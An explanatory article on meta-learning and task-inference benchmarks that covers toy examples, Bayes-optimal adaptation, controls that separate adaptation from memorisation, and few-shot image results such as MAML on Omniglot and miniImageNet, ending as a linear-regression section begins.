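# Meta-learning and task-inference benchmarks for AI agents: what they measure and how well they separate adaptation from memorisation

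## What these benchmarks test, and three ways to earn a good score

Meta-learning and task-inference benchmarks test how well an AI system handles a problem it has not seen before. The system gets a few worked examples, or a few tries of its own, and has to work out from these what the problem is. These benchmarks are meant to measure what the system learns during the test, whereas most AI tests measure what it can already do. Researchers have built them from handwritten characters, photographs, robot-arm movements, grid puzzles and video games, and more recently from databases and code repositories that an agent built on a large language model has to navigate.

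A system can earn a good score in three ways. It may have worked the problem out, used a hint to identify a problem it had already seen in training, or recalled a stored answer without needing a hint. A toy game shows why these are hard to tell apart.

An agent, meaning a program that takes actions and observes their results, is in a room with four buttons and has five presses. One button gives a point every time the agent presses it, and the other three never do. If the agent ignores the results, each press has a one-in-four chance of earning a point, so its expected score is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. A better strategy is to try a new button each time until one gives a point, then keep pressing that one. The chance of a point is then 0.25 on the first press, 0.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third. By the fourth press, the agent has either found the right button or has only one left to try, so the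 last two presses are certain to earn points. The expected score is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 = 3.5.

### Tasks, training and testing

A task is one problem with its own rule, goal or labelling, which the system has to work out. "The second button pays" is one of the four possible tasks in the room. The latent is the variable that fixes the rule and that the agent never observes directly, in this case the number of the paying button. A task distribution is the set of possible tasks with their probabilities, here a quarter each.

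In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers define a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each move. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that tasks in one distribution usually share their states and actions but differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting point. The buttons fit that pattern, since only the reward moves. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) give another example in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a racing game in which each track is slippery to a different degree and the driver has to find out how slippery the current one is. With images, one task might be to sort cats from dogs, and the next to sort cats from horses.

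Meta-training is training across many such tasks. The agent plays one and adapts to it, and the training procedure then adjusts whatever carries over between tasks so that the agent adapts better to the next one. At meta-test, that part stays fixed, and the agent faces tasks held out of training, with a small budget for each. An attempt is one play of a task from start to end (papers write "episode" or "trial"). A system's context is whatever it receives or gathers about the current task, such as labelled examples, or its own presses and the rewards they produced.

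The best score an agent can get depends on when rewards start to count. Some benchmarks let the agent explore for a few attempts first, and others count rewards from the first step. With one free attempt, the button agent can use five presses to search and then score the full 5 on the next attempt, but its best possible average is 3.5 if rewards count from the start.

An agent adapts when the context changes its behaviour on the current task in a way that improves performance. It relies on memorisation when its success comes from stored answers or tasks and would be the same without the context.

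### Where the adaptation happens

One place is the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the standard example, meta-trains a good starting point. On a new task the agent collects some data with its starting weights φ₀ and takes a gradient step,

φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇J(φ₀),

where J estimates the reward on this task and α sets the size of the step. Meta-training tunes φ₀ so that the agent does well after the step, whatever it did before. As Beck and colleagues describe it, such an agent can update only once it has collected full attempts. In the button room it would therefore expect 1.25 on its first attempt, however well it adapted afterwards, and a benchmark that counted only first attempts would miss its learning entirely.

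A network can also adapt through its memory while its weights stay fixed. RL² ("fast RL via slow RL") uses a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. If pressing button one brings no payment, the hidden state changes in a way that makes the network more likely to press a different button. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) illustrates this kind of adaptation with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal predictor has to remember only the number of heads n and the number of tosses t. It then predicts heads with probability (n + 1)/(t + 2), so three heads in four tosses give 4/6. When the researchers trained a network with 20 memory cells on many simulated coins and plotted its internal states, the states formed almost the same grid of counts, though nobody had programmed the network to count. Training hid each coin's bias (a latent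 variable) from the network, so it could improve its predictions only by using the past tosses.

For a language model, the context is in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as meta-training and prompting as a way to steer the trained predictor towards one task. It also derives limits on prompting: some target tasks can be reached only by changing the model's weights. In an agent, the harness (the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions) determines what stays in the prompt.

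*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares adapting through the prompt with adapting through the weights. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted 109 problems in four environments, such as one code repository or one database, where experience with earlier problems could help with later ones. The model solved 28.8% when it carried nothing over. Replaying earlier attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the prompt. With old attempts in the prompt, the model looked things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the current problem and reused what had worked before.

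Whether an agent adapts through memory or gradient updates also affects which tests it does well on. According to Beck and colleagues, memory-based agents adapt within a few steps but often fail outside their training distribution, while gradient-based agents need more data but can keep learning on unfamiliar tasks.

### Task inference and the best possible player

Task inference means using the context to narrow down which task one is in. Its exact form is Bayes' rule:

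p(task | context) ∝ p(context | task) p(task)

The last factor, the prior, is how common each task is. The factor before it is how likely the observations would be if that were the task. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we multiply the two factors for each task, then rescale the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. In the button room, every task starts at 1/4. If the agent presses button one and gets nothing, the posterior becomes 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, because that outcome is impossible if button one gives the reward and certain otherwise. A second failure, on a different button, leaves the remaining two at 1/2 each, and a reward raises the pressed button to 1. An agent that stores these four probabilities does not need to remember its presses, because the posterior contains everything in the history that bears on what to do next.

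Bayes-optimal adaptation is the policy with the highest expected total reward over the task distribution, given that the agent does not know which task it has. In the button room, this is the 3.5-point strategy. By press t, an agent has tried at most t different buttons, so its chance of a payment on that press is at most t/4, or 1 from the fourth press on. The searching agent reaches this maximum on every press.

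An optimal agent may give up reward to gain information. If we add a switch that gives no points but lights up the button that does, the Bayes-optimal agent uses its first press on the switch and collects 4 points from the remaining four presses. If it had only one press, it would try a button instead, for an expected 0.25 points. Posterior sampling, a simpler method, draws one task from the posterior and acts as if that task were certain. It never presses the switch, because an agent that already knew which button to press would have no use for it.

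But Bayes-optimality is always relative to a distribution of tasks. If the prior gives a task zero probability, no amount of context will raise that probability. Beck and colleagues report that, in practice, methods built on task inference fail when a new task does not fit the representation they learned in meta-training.

### Three sources of the same score

If all four tasks appeared in meta-training, the searching agent uses its presses only to identify which of the four it is facing. This is task recognition, the easy form of task inference. It is adaptation, since the rewards change what the agent does, but the task is not new to the agent.

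Learning a new rule is harder. Suppose that at meta-test the payment moves one button to the right each time the agent collects it, and from the last button back to the first. An agent that knew this rule would still average 3.5 points. An agent that has learned only about rooms where the paying button stays the same finds that button within four presses, stays there, and ends with 1 point, which is worse than the 1.25 it would average by pressing at random. To do better, it has to notice that an expected payment didn't come and revise its assumption about what kind of room it is in. Five presses give it little chance to do so, which is one reason tests of rule learning need longer tasks or repeated attempts.

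Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction between recognition and learning for language models in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds an intermediate case, where familiar parts are combined in a new way. The tests it proposes keep the objects and movements the same and change only what the demonstration has to convey: which of two known bins to use, a new mix of known constraints, or a rule for matching object sizes to slots, drawn from a family of rules left out of training. The distinction is not sharp, because a network trained on many coins will predict flips of a coin whose exact bias it never saw, and whether that coin counts as new depends on how finely one groups coins by bias.

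Recall involves no inference from the context. Suppose the wall colour in training always indicated the right button, with red for the first, blue for the second, and so on. An agent that uses the colour scores 5, which is 1.5 more than the best possible learner. Because the colour reveals the latent, training no longer pushes the agent to track the payments, as it pushed the coin network to count. In rooms where the colour is unrelated to the button, the agent's score falls to about 1.25. A few-shot image classifier can likewise learn to ignore its examples.

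An average benchmark score of 3.5 could come from the searching agent or from one that recalls the answer in 60% of the rooms and guesses in the rest, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1.25 is also 3.5. Hoppmann and Scholz argue more generally that test performance alone is "often insufficient" to characterise adaptation, and that researchers seldom define the other measures they need, such as the speed of adaptation.

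### Success at once is a different ability

Reading the wall is legitimate if the colour code holds in every room, including rooms the agent has never entered. The wall reader then scores 5 in a new room from its first press. This is zero-shot generalisation, which means succeeding at a new task without first learning from examples or feedback on it. In a typical setup from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trains on 200 levels of a video game from the Procgen suite and then plays levels from the game's full range. A good agent runs and jumps well in all of them without having to discover a hidden rule in each.

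Benchmarks blur the two because of how they score attempts. The survey defines zero-shot performance as the reward within a single attempt, and notes that an agent with a memory can adapt during that attempt. The searching agent does this, so its 3.5 would count as zero-shot under such a protocol. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a set of 268 tasks for embodied agents, is designed to keep the two apart. It reports a score without any learning phase alongside scores on the same advanced tasks after the agent has worked through two related basic tasks.

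### The basic controls

Each control alters one thing about the room to test whether the score changes. The table gives expected points for the three agents, assuming memory carries over to a second attempt in the same room.

| Agent | Training rooms | Training rooms, payments hidden | New rooms, colours meaningless | Same new room, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
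| Searches, then stays | 3.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Reads the wall | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Hiding the payments gives a no-context baseline, which is the score a system gets without access to the context or to its memory of earlier attempts. The system earns this score without adapting. Researchers have to measure this baseline rather than assume that it equals chance. For example, if button one pays in 70% of rooms, an agent that always presses it scores 3.5 on average.

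A current version comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, whose tasks include 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table and column names. They run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once fresh for each question, and call the difference the gain. Their reason is that a strong model can earn a high reward "with no learning at all". To compare across domains they divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

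normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum − score without)

The best system in their June 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, reached 25.4%.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an agent with well-organised notes can score well on a memory benchmark without genuine learning, and proposes a second score with the relevant notes withheld. By that standard, an agent that writes "third button" on a pad and scores 5 next time has not learned anything. The standard seems too strict as a definition of adaptation, since the note came from the context and improved the score, but it is fair for claims that the agent has become better at rooms in general.

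Comparing early attempts with later ones shows whether an agent is improving. The searching agent's chance of success rises from 0.25 to 1 over its five presses, while the random presser's stays at 0.25. But more tries also give an agent more chances to succeed by luck. An agent pressing at random hits the rewarded button at least once in 76% of rooms (1 − 0.75⁵), so if a benchmark counts any success within five tries, scores will rise with the number of tries even when the agent learns nothing. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) controls for this with an agent that gets the same number of retries but keeps its initial memory frozen. Mirtaheri and colleagues instead score each problem before the agent has adapted to it, so only experience from earlier problems can help.

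If researchers know the optimal score, they can work out how much adaptation was possible. By the formula above, the searching agent's normalised gain is (3.5 − 1.25)/(5 − 1.25), or 60%, even though no agent could play the game better. A figure such as 25.4% is hard to interpret because, as Asawa and colleagues acknowledge, many of their tasks have no clearly defined optimal learner. Knowing the optimum also helps researchers detect leaks, since an average reliably above 3.5 in the button room means that the agent is getting information from something other than the presses.

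In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) chose 14 tasks simple enough that the optimal behaviour can be computed. In ten of them, a network predicts the next observation, and in the other four it chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After meta-training, their recurrent networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agent. This is good evidence that meta-training can produce real inference on small problems drawn from the training distribution.

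Held-out tasks, which are absent from training, are the most familiar control and the easiest to overrate. Results are often summarised by the generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score. The wall reader's gap of 3.75 shows that it did not adapt, but the searching agent and the random presser both have a gap of zero, so a small gap is not evidence of adaptation. How the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks also matters. Repainting the wall gives a new setting of a familiar kind of task, while the moving payment is a new kind. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test for general-purpose agents, applies this distinction strictly. It counts a changed name or constant as a variation, and a new family must have both different content and a different form of solution.

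Even then, its designers add that the unseen tasks may resemble material from a model's pretraining. A researcher can list every room the button agent trained in, but nobody can list everything a language model trained on. If the model has read about a game with moving payments, the moving button may already be a familiar task.

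## Few-shot image tasks: Omniglot, miniImageNet and the learner that ignored its examples

Memorisation is easier to study in image classifiers than in language models because researchers can list every task a classifier was meta-trained on. For years they relied on two image collections, Omniglot (handwritten characters) and miniImageNet (small photographs). Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum released Omniglot as a benchmark in 2015 with five challenge tasks, and classifying a new character from a single example was only one of them (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019). Oriol Vinyals and colleagues added miniImageNet in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016).

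Omniglot and miniImageNet are now mostly of historical interest. In recent work the format seems to serve as a teaching example. Hoppmann and Scholz (May 2026) explain meta-training with tasks that have two kinds of animal and one labelled picture of each, then move on to reinforcement learning. They leave out methods that classify by comparing distances, which did well on the two benchmarks, because those methods contributed little to the agents they are interested in.

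### One task, step by step

Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. MiniImageNet has 100 object classes, each with 600 photographs shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The usual miniImageNet split uses 64 classes for meta-training, 16 for validation (choosing settings such as the length of training) and 20 for meta-test.

An N-way K-shot task asks a system to tell N classes apart after K labelled examples of each. A 5-way 1-shot task on miniImageNet goes like this:

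1. A program picks five of the 20 held-out classes at random.
2. It numbers them from 1 to 5, also at random.
3. It picks one photograph from each class. These five photographs and their numbers are the support set, which is the system's context.
4. It picks more photographs from the same five classes and withholds their numbers. These are the query set.
5. The system predicts a number for each query photograph, and its score is the share it gets right.

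Guessing scores 20% on a miniImageNet task with five classes. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) averaged results over 600 tasks, with 16 query photographs per class, because a single task gives a noisy result. The 20 test classes can form 15,504 different groups of five, so a test task rarely repeats, though all of them use the same 20 classes. The first miniImageNet results came in 2016, when the best version of Matching Networks scored 46.6% with one example per class and 60.0% with five.

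The test classes are new to the system, but both meta-training and testing consist of sorting photographs into five kinds of object.

### One pass of MAML

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced MAML, a method that learns a starting point for fine-tuning, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), a year after miniImageNet. On image tasks, its steps reduce a loss (a measure of error) instead of increasing a reward. Each pass has an inner loop and an outer loop.

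In the inner loop, the system takes the gradient step from φ₀ to φ₁ described earlier, separately for each task and on that task's support set. In the outer loop, it measures how well each task's adapted weights φ₁ do on that task's query set, adds up the losses, and moves the shared starting point so that the total falls:

φ₀ ← φ₀ − η∇ΣL_query(φ₁)

The second gradient is with respect to φ₀, although the loss depends on φ₁. Suppose the model is a single number φ and the loss on a task is (φ − c)², where c is 2 in one task and 6 in the other. With a step size of α = 0.25, an inner step moves φ halfway to c. Starting from 0, the model reaches 1 in the first task and 3 in the second, with query losses of 1 and 9. Raising the starting point slightly would raise each result by half as much, and the outer gradient includes that factor of a half because it is taken through the inner gradient step.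 After many passes the starting point settles at 4, which solves neither task but is the best place to start if either may come up. One step from there leads to 3 in the first task or 5 in the second.

If the input also identified the task, a network could output 2 or 6 with zero loss before the inner step, and the support set would add no information.

### Why the labels change from task to task

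In the standard benchmarks, the random numbering in step 2 prevents this. Dogs may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next, so the system has to find the current number for dogs in the support set.

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) pointed out the importance of shuffling labels between tasks. It calls a set of tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all. Shuffled labels make tasks mutually exclusive because the same photograph needs different answers in different tasks. If labels are fixed, so that dogs are always class 1, for example, one function can solve every training task without using the support labels, and nothing in ordinary training discourages that function.

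Their definition of complete memorisation is

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the prediction, D the support set, x the query input and θ the meta-trained weights. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Once we know the query and the weights, in other words, the support set reveals nothing more about the prediction. We could swap it for another task's support set and get the same answer.

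This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model stores individual training images. A model that memorises in Yin and colleagues' sense stores a whole function for each task, so it may classify new photographs of the training classes well but fail on new tasks. Memorisation is harmful only when the query lacks information needed for the correct answer, because the model does not use the support set to supply it.

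Shuffling is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the patient's past responses are the support set. Drugs can't be assigned to symptoms at random to make the system use those responses. If there were few training patients, the system could recognise each one and ignore their past responses. It would then do no better on a new patient than a model trained in the ordinary way on everyone's data.

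### The pose experiment

To test this, Yin and colleagues built a set of tasks in which shuffling makes no sense. They used 65 3D models of objects such as sofas and aeroplanes, 50 for meta-training and 15 for meta-test. For each object, a simulator rendered 100 greyscale pictures of it lying on a table in random orientations. The task is to predict, as a number from 0 to 10, how far the object has turned from its canonical pose, a reference direction fixed separately for each object. Each task has 15 pictures with answers and 15 query pictures.

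Pictures of a new object don't show which direction counts as zero, so the network needs the support set to find the answer. But for the training objects, it can memorise the 50 reference directions, recognise each object, and ignore the support set.

Many of the networks did so. MAML's mean squared error on the new objects was 5.39. A conditional neural process, which condenses the support set into a list of numbers and feeds it to the predictor along with the query, had an error of 8.48. If the orientations are spread evenly over the scale, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3 (100/12), so the conditional neural process had learned nothing that helped with a new object. Standard remedies for overfitting helped little. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the conditional neural process's error only to 6.86.

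Whether a training run ended in memorisation or adaptation depended on the random starting weights and the order of the data. The runs that memorised had lower training error, so picking the run with the best training score would have selected one that memorised. The two solutions are much easier to compare in linear regression, where both have exact formulas, than with photographs, where one can only infer which solution a network has found.

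### A price on stored information

Yin and colleagues' remedy starts from the fact that memorising takes up room. A network that knows 50 reference directions has to store them in its weights, while one that reads them from the support set does not. So they add a price on stored information to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + β · D(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

Each penalised weight becomes a bell curve instead of a fixed number, and q is the collection of these curves. The reference r is a standard bell curve that contains no information about the tasks. The term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the learned curves move away from the reference, and β sets how heavily this is penalised. The penalty applies only to weights that stay fixed during adaptation, so it does not discourage using the support set.

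With the penalty, MAML's error fell from 5.39 to 2.26 and the neural process's from 8.48 to 2.89. If the penalty's coefficient β is too small, the network memorises, and if it is too large, the weights cannot hold enough information to do the task. Both learners were still far from precise. MAML's error of 2.26 corresponds to a typical miss of 1.5 on the scale, or about 54 degrees if 10 stands for a full turn.

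An earlier version of the penalty limited how much information from the query picture could pass through the network, and it sometimes failed. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network computed the angle first and then passed on only the angle, which takes very little information.

They also turned off the shuffling in the standard benchmarks, so each class kept the same number throughout. In the table below, accuracy before adaptation is a no-context baseline, since the network has not yet used the support set.

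| Benchmark with fixed labels | Method | Training accuracy before adaptation | Test accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.2% | 7.8% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MAML with penalty | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | MAML with penalty | 20.0% | 43.6% |

Guessing gives 5% accuracy on Omniglot and 20% on miniImageNet. Plain MAML was almost perfect on its training tasks before adapting to any examples, but close to guessing on new tasks. With the penalty, its accuracy was at chance before adaptation and much higher afterwards. The miniImageNet result is less impressive, though, because simply giving each query the label of its nearest support image scored 41.1%, only 2.5 points lower.

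### Scrambling the answers on purpose

A year later, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, proposed changing the data rather than the network. Ordinary data augmentation alters an image but keeps its label, so a rotated cat is still labelled a cat. Their method keeps the image and changes the label consistently within each task, for example by shuffling the labels. They compare the shuffle to an encryption key, which the system can recover only by comparing the support images with their scrambled labels.

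Angles have no order to shuffle, but one can add the same random offset ε to every angle in a task, support and query alike. If the system can undo the scrambling once it knows ε, then

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε),

where H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits, X is the picture, Y the true answer and Y′ the scrambled one. Four equally likely offsets add two bits of uncertainty that the picture cannot remove, so the system has to get those two bits from the support set. A network that has learned all 50 reference directions no longer knows the answer.

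On the pose task, this reduced MAML's error from 3.74 to 2.34, about as low as the information penalty had brought it. The starting figure is lower than Yin and colleagues' 5.39 because Rajendran and colleagues removed the baseline's weight decay, which had been raising its error. Part of the original gap between MAML and its repaired version therefore came from the weight decay setting. *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (2023) reuses the task as a standard benchmark, with the same 50 and 15 objects.

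Rajendran and colleagues also measured how much shuffling the label numbers helps on miniImageNet. They trained MAML on 5-way 1-shot tasks formed in three ways. It scored 30.2% with fixed groups of five classes and fixed numbers, 42.7% with the same groups and shuffled numbers, and 46.0% with shuffled numbers and new groups each time, which is the usual procedure. Shuffling the numbers accounted for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained.

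Prototypical networks, by contrast, assign a query to the class whose average support image is nearest. They scored 32.5% whether the numbers were fixed or shuffled, and 37.2% with new groups. They always take their answer from the support labels, so they cannot work without them, and the order of the numbers makes no difference. Their low score with fixed groups must therefore have another cause, which Rajendran and colleagues call learner overfitting. In this failure, the system uses the support set in a way that works only on the training tasks. MAML showed both kinds of failure with fixed groups, depending on the random seed.

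MAML can avoid memorisation even when labels are fixed. On 5-way Omniglot with fixed groups, Rajendran and colleagues' version reached 98.1% accuracy, against 98.7% with the usual shuffling, whereas Yin and colleagues' version reached only 7.8% in the 20-way case. The two set-ups differ in several ways, and Rajendran and colleagues stopped training early, before the model could overfit. They conclude that having enough training data can be sufficient to prevent memorisation.

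*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) objects that adding noise to labels gives the altered tasks no additional information, though it grants that the noise makes predictions depend more on the support set, by exactly H(ε). The objection seems correct but not very damaging, because a label offset still forces the network to use its examples even though it can't introduce new objects.

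### How little had to change at test time

Shuffling prevented recall, but it did not guarantee that the networks were learning much during the test. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) examined whether they were, distinguishing two ways in which MAML could work. In rapid learning, the inner loop changes the network substantially to suit each task. In feature reuse, meta-training has already produced good features (internal descriptions of an image, such as its textures and shapes), and the inner loop hardly changes them.

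The last layer, or head, has to change between tasks, because output 3 may mean "frog" in one task and "car" in the next. Raghu and colleagues tested whether the rest of the network, the body, changes too. They trained MAML normally, then froze layers at test time so that the inner loop could not alter them. Freezing all four layers of the body lowered accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's output before and after adaptation on a scale where 1 means identical. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

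They then removed the body's inner loop from training as well. This method, called ANIL (for "almost no inner loop"), scored 46.7% and 61.5%. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot it scored 96.2%, against 93.7% for MAML. Finally, they removed the head at test time and labelled each query from the support images whose features were most similar. This scored 48.0% from one example, without changing any weights during the test.

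Meta-training may still have been necessary to get such features, and Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that it was. They trained the same small network as an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once and tested its features with the same similarity rule. It scored 39.7%, compared with 48.4% for features from MAML.

Other researchers got the opposite result with larger networks and better-tuned baselines. Chen and colleagues trained a network on ordinary classification, froze it, and fitted a new last layer to each test task's support set. In their 1-shot miniImageNet results, as Raghu and colleagues quote them, a baseline of this type scored 48.24%, MAML 46.47%, and the stronger meta-learner Relation Network 49.31%. Chen and colleagues also found that the differences between methods shrank with deeper networks, and that earlier papers had sometimes underestimated the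 baseline, for example by training it without data augmentation.

In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) merged all the meta-training tasks into one 64-class problem, trained a 12-layer network on it, and froze the network. For each test task, they fitted a new linear classifier to the network's features for the support set. This method scored 62.02% with one example per class and 79.64% with five. MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learner with the same type of network, scored about the same, at 62.64% and 78.63%. Training a second copy of the network to imitate the first one's outputs raised the scores to 64.82% and 82.14%, above every meta-learner in their comparison.

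These experiments differ in network size and final classifier, and either difference could explain why ordinary training performed poorly for Raghu and colleagues but very well for Tian and colleagues. Scores on this leaderboard are also a risky measure of progress, because much of the rise from MAML's 48.7% to above 60% coincided with a move to bigger networks.

### Solving tasks without the support labels

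Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, asked whether the tasks needed their labelled examples. They trained a prototypical network as usual. At test time they hid the support labels and clustered the support images by similarity, given only the number of classes and the number of images in each. They then used the average of each cluster in place of a class average. They used the labels only for scoring, matching clusters to class numbers in the way that best agreed with the true labels.

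The table below shows Huang and colleagues' results. The first five rows are 5-shot tasks, which give five examples per class. The bird and traffic sign images come from outside the network's training photographs.

| Test tasks | With support labels | Support labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| tieredImageNet (a larger relative of miniImageNet), 5-way | 84.0% | 75.4% |
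| miniImageNet, 5-way | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Birds, after training on miniImageNet, 5-way | 61.4% | 44.6% |
| Traffic signs, after training on ImageNet, varying tasks | 46.1% | 22.0% |

On Omniglot, the labels improved accuracy by less than a percentage point. Someone who has never seen Mongolian writing can still sort Mongolian characters into matching groups, because "same character" means the same thing in every alphabet. Huang and colleagues contrast this with a set of shapes that vary in form, colour and border. Nobody can know how to group those shapes until somebody labels a few, so that task would test adaptation.

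The labels were still needed to show which group is number 1 and which is number 2, but only because the benchmark shuffles the numbers. This shuffling forces a system to read the support labels, though on Omniglot the numbering is all it can learn from them.

The result is less extreme on miniImageNet, where the system kept roughly four-fifths of its lead over guessing without labels. On the bird images it kept about three-fifths. The labels matter more as the test images differ more from the training images, but even there the meta-learners did worse than a plain baseline. In the results Huang and colleagues reproduce from Chen and colleagues, the baseline scored 65.57% on the birds, prototypical networks 62.02% and MAML 51.34%. Fine-tuning has since become a serious rival to meta-reinforcement learning on robot-arm tasks as well.

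One can reply that none of this counts against meta-learning, because experience with many tasks made new tasks easier to learn, and it shouldn't matter whether the benefit comes from the features or from a clever update rule. Tian and colleagues say that a system can learn to learn simply by acquiring a good embedding, which is a network's internal description of an image. They define the aim of meta-learning as finding the embedding on which a simple classifier makes the fewest errors across tasks.

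The reply is hard to fault on definitions. Fitting a new last layer to five photographs is also adaptation, since a system without the labels could only guess which number each class had been given. But a result of 80% on miniImageNet had looked like evidence that a network could acquire new concepts quickly, and a frozen network with a linear classifier on top can match it. The score shows that the features suit the test classes, but gives very little evidence of how the system would perform on a task that its features do not suit.

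### Omniglot fills up, and Meta-Dataset

By 2019 Omniglot classification no longer separated good methods from mediocre ones, partly because methods had improved and partly because the test had changed. In the original version, all 20 characters in a task belong to one alphabet. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work instead mixes characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. Lake and colleagues complained in their 2019 report that new splits and procedures had made classification easier, and that there had been less progress on the other four of the five tasks they had proposed, which include drawing new examples of a character and dividing it into strokes. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) later offered synthetic printed characters as a harder replacement.

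Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed *Meta-Dataset* to be a larger and harder benchmark. They thought miniImageNet was also nearing its limit, because most recent methods scored about the same on it after accounting for network size. Their benchmark combines ten existing image datasets, including ImageNet, Omniglot and collections of aircraft, birds, fungi, textures and quick sketches. Two of the ten, a set of traffic signs and a set of everyday scenes called MSCOCO, are held out of training.

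The tasks are also less uniform. A program picks a collection, then usually between 5 and 50 classes from it, and then an uneven number of support images per class, up to 500 in total. For Omniglot, it takes all the characters from one alphabet, as in the original test. For ImageNet, it uses the tree of categories to produce some tasks with closely related classes. The ImageNet training and test classes come from separate branches of that tree, so every test class is a kind of device and no training class is. A method's overall result is its average rank across the ten collections.

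The tasks were difficult again. For methods trained on ImageNet alone, the best Omniglot score was 63.4%, and training on eight of the collections raised it only to 86.6%. Proto-MAML, a new method that begins MAML's inner loop from a prototypical network's classifier, had the best average rank. Plain fine-tuning was close behind the leaders, and on the held-out traffic signs it scored 66.8%, against 50.9% for the best meta-learner. Some of these rankings may reflect tuning, because MAML's scores rose significantly shortly before publication, after a colleague suggested larger inner-loop steps.

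Triantafillou and colleagues also isolated the contribution of meta-training by comparing a meta-learner with a version that used the same rule for classifying queries but took its features from ordinary training. Meta-training usually gave a small advantage when both versions trained on ImageNet alone. When they trained on all the available collections, the advantage often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes made results worse.

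However, some evidence suggests that changing the features at test time helps when the images are unfamiliar. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a variant of MAML that updates only the body of the network in the inner loop, the opposite of ANIL. BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset. Feature reuse may therefore reflect what was needed to score well on miniImageNet more than the limits of meta-learning.

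Meta-Dataset later grew to 13 collections. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes the usual practice of reporting two results, one after training on ImageNet only and one after training on eight collections. The second is easier to misread, because the test classes from those eight collections are new but the image styles are not. *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality* (2022) found that picking classes uniformly at random had filled tieredImageNet with coarse tasks, whose classes have little in common, while industrial users mostly need to tell similar things apart.

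All of these tests assume that the network producing the features was never trained on the test classes. In 2016, *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* compared its method with a network that had been trained on the test labels, and noted that the comparison was therefore not really one-shot. With 64 training classes, anyone can check for such an overlap.

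## Linear regression from examples: how many training tasks it takes to stop memorising

When training and test classes overlap, a system could have recalled an answer, but the overlap doesn't prove that it did. To check, researchers would compare the system's answer with the answers that recall and learning would each produce. In linear regression, they can calculate both.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set up the experiment that later work builds on. Each task is a hidden linear function, y = w·x, and its latent is the list of coefficients w. A program picks w at random, picks some inputs x, computes the outputs, and shows the pairs one at a time to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer predicts each y before it appears. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so its predictions can improve only if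 it uses the earlier pairs, which is called in-context learning.

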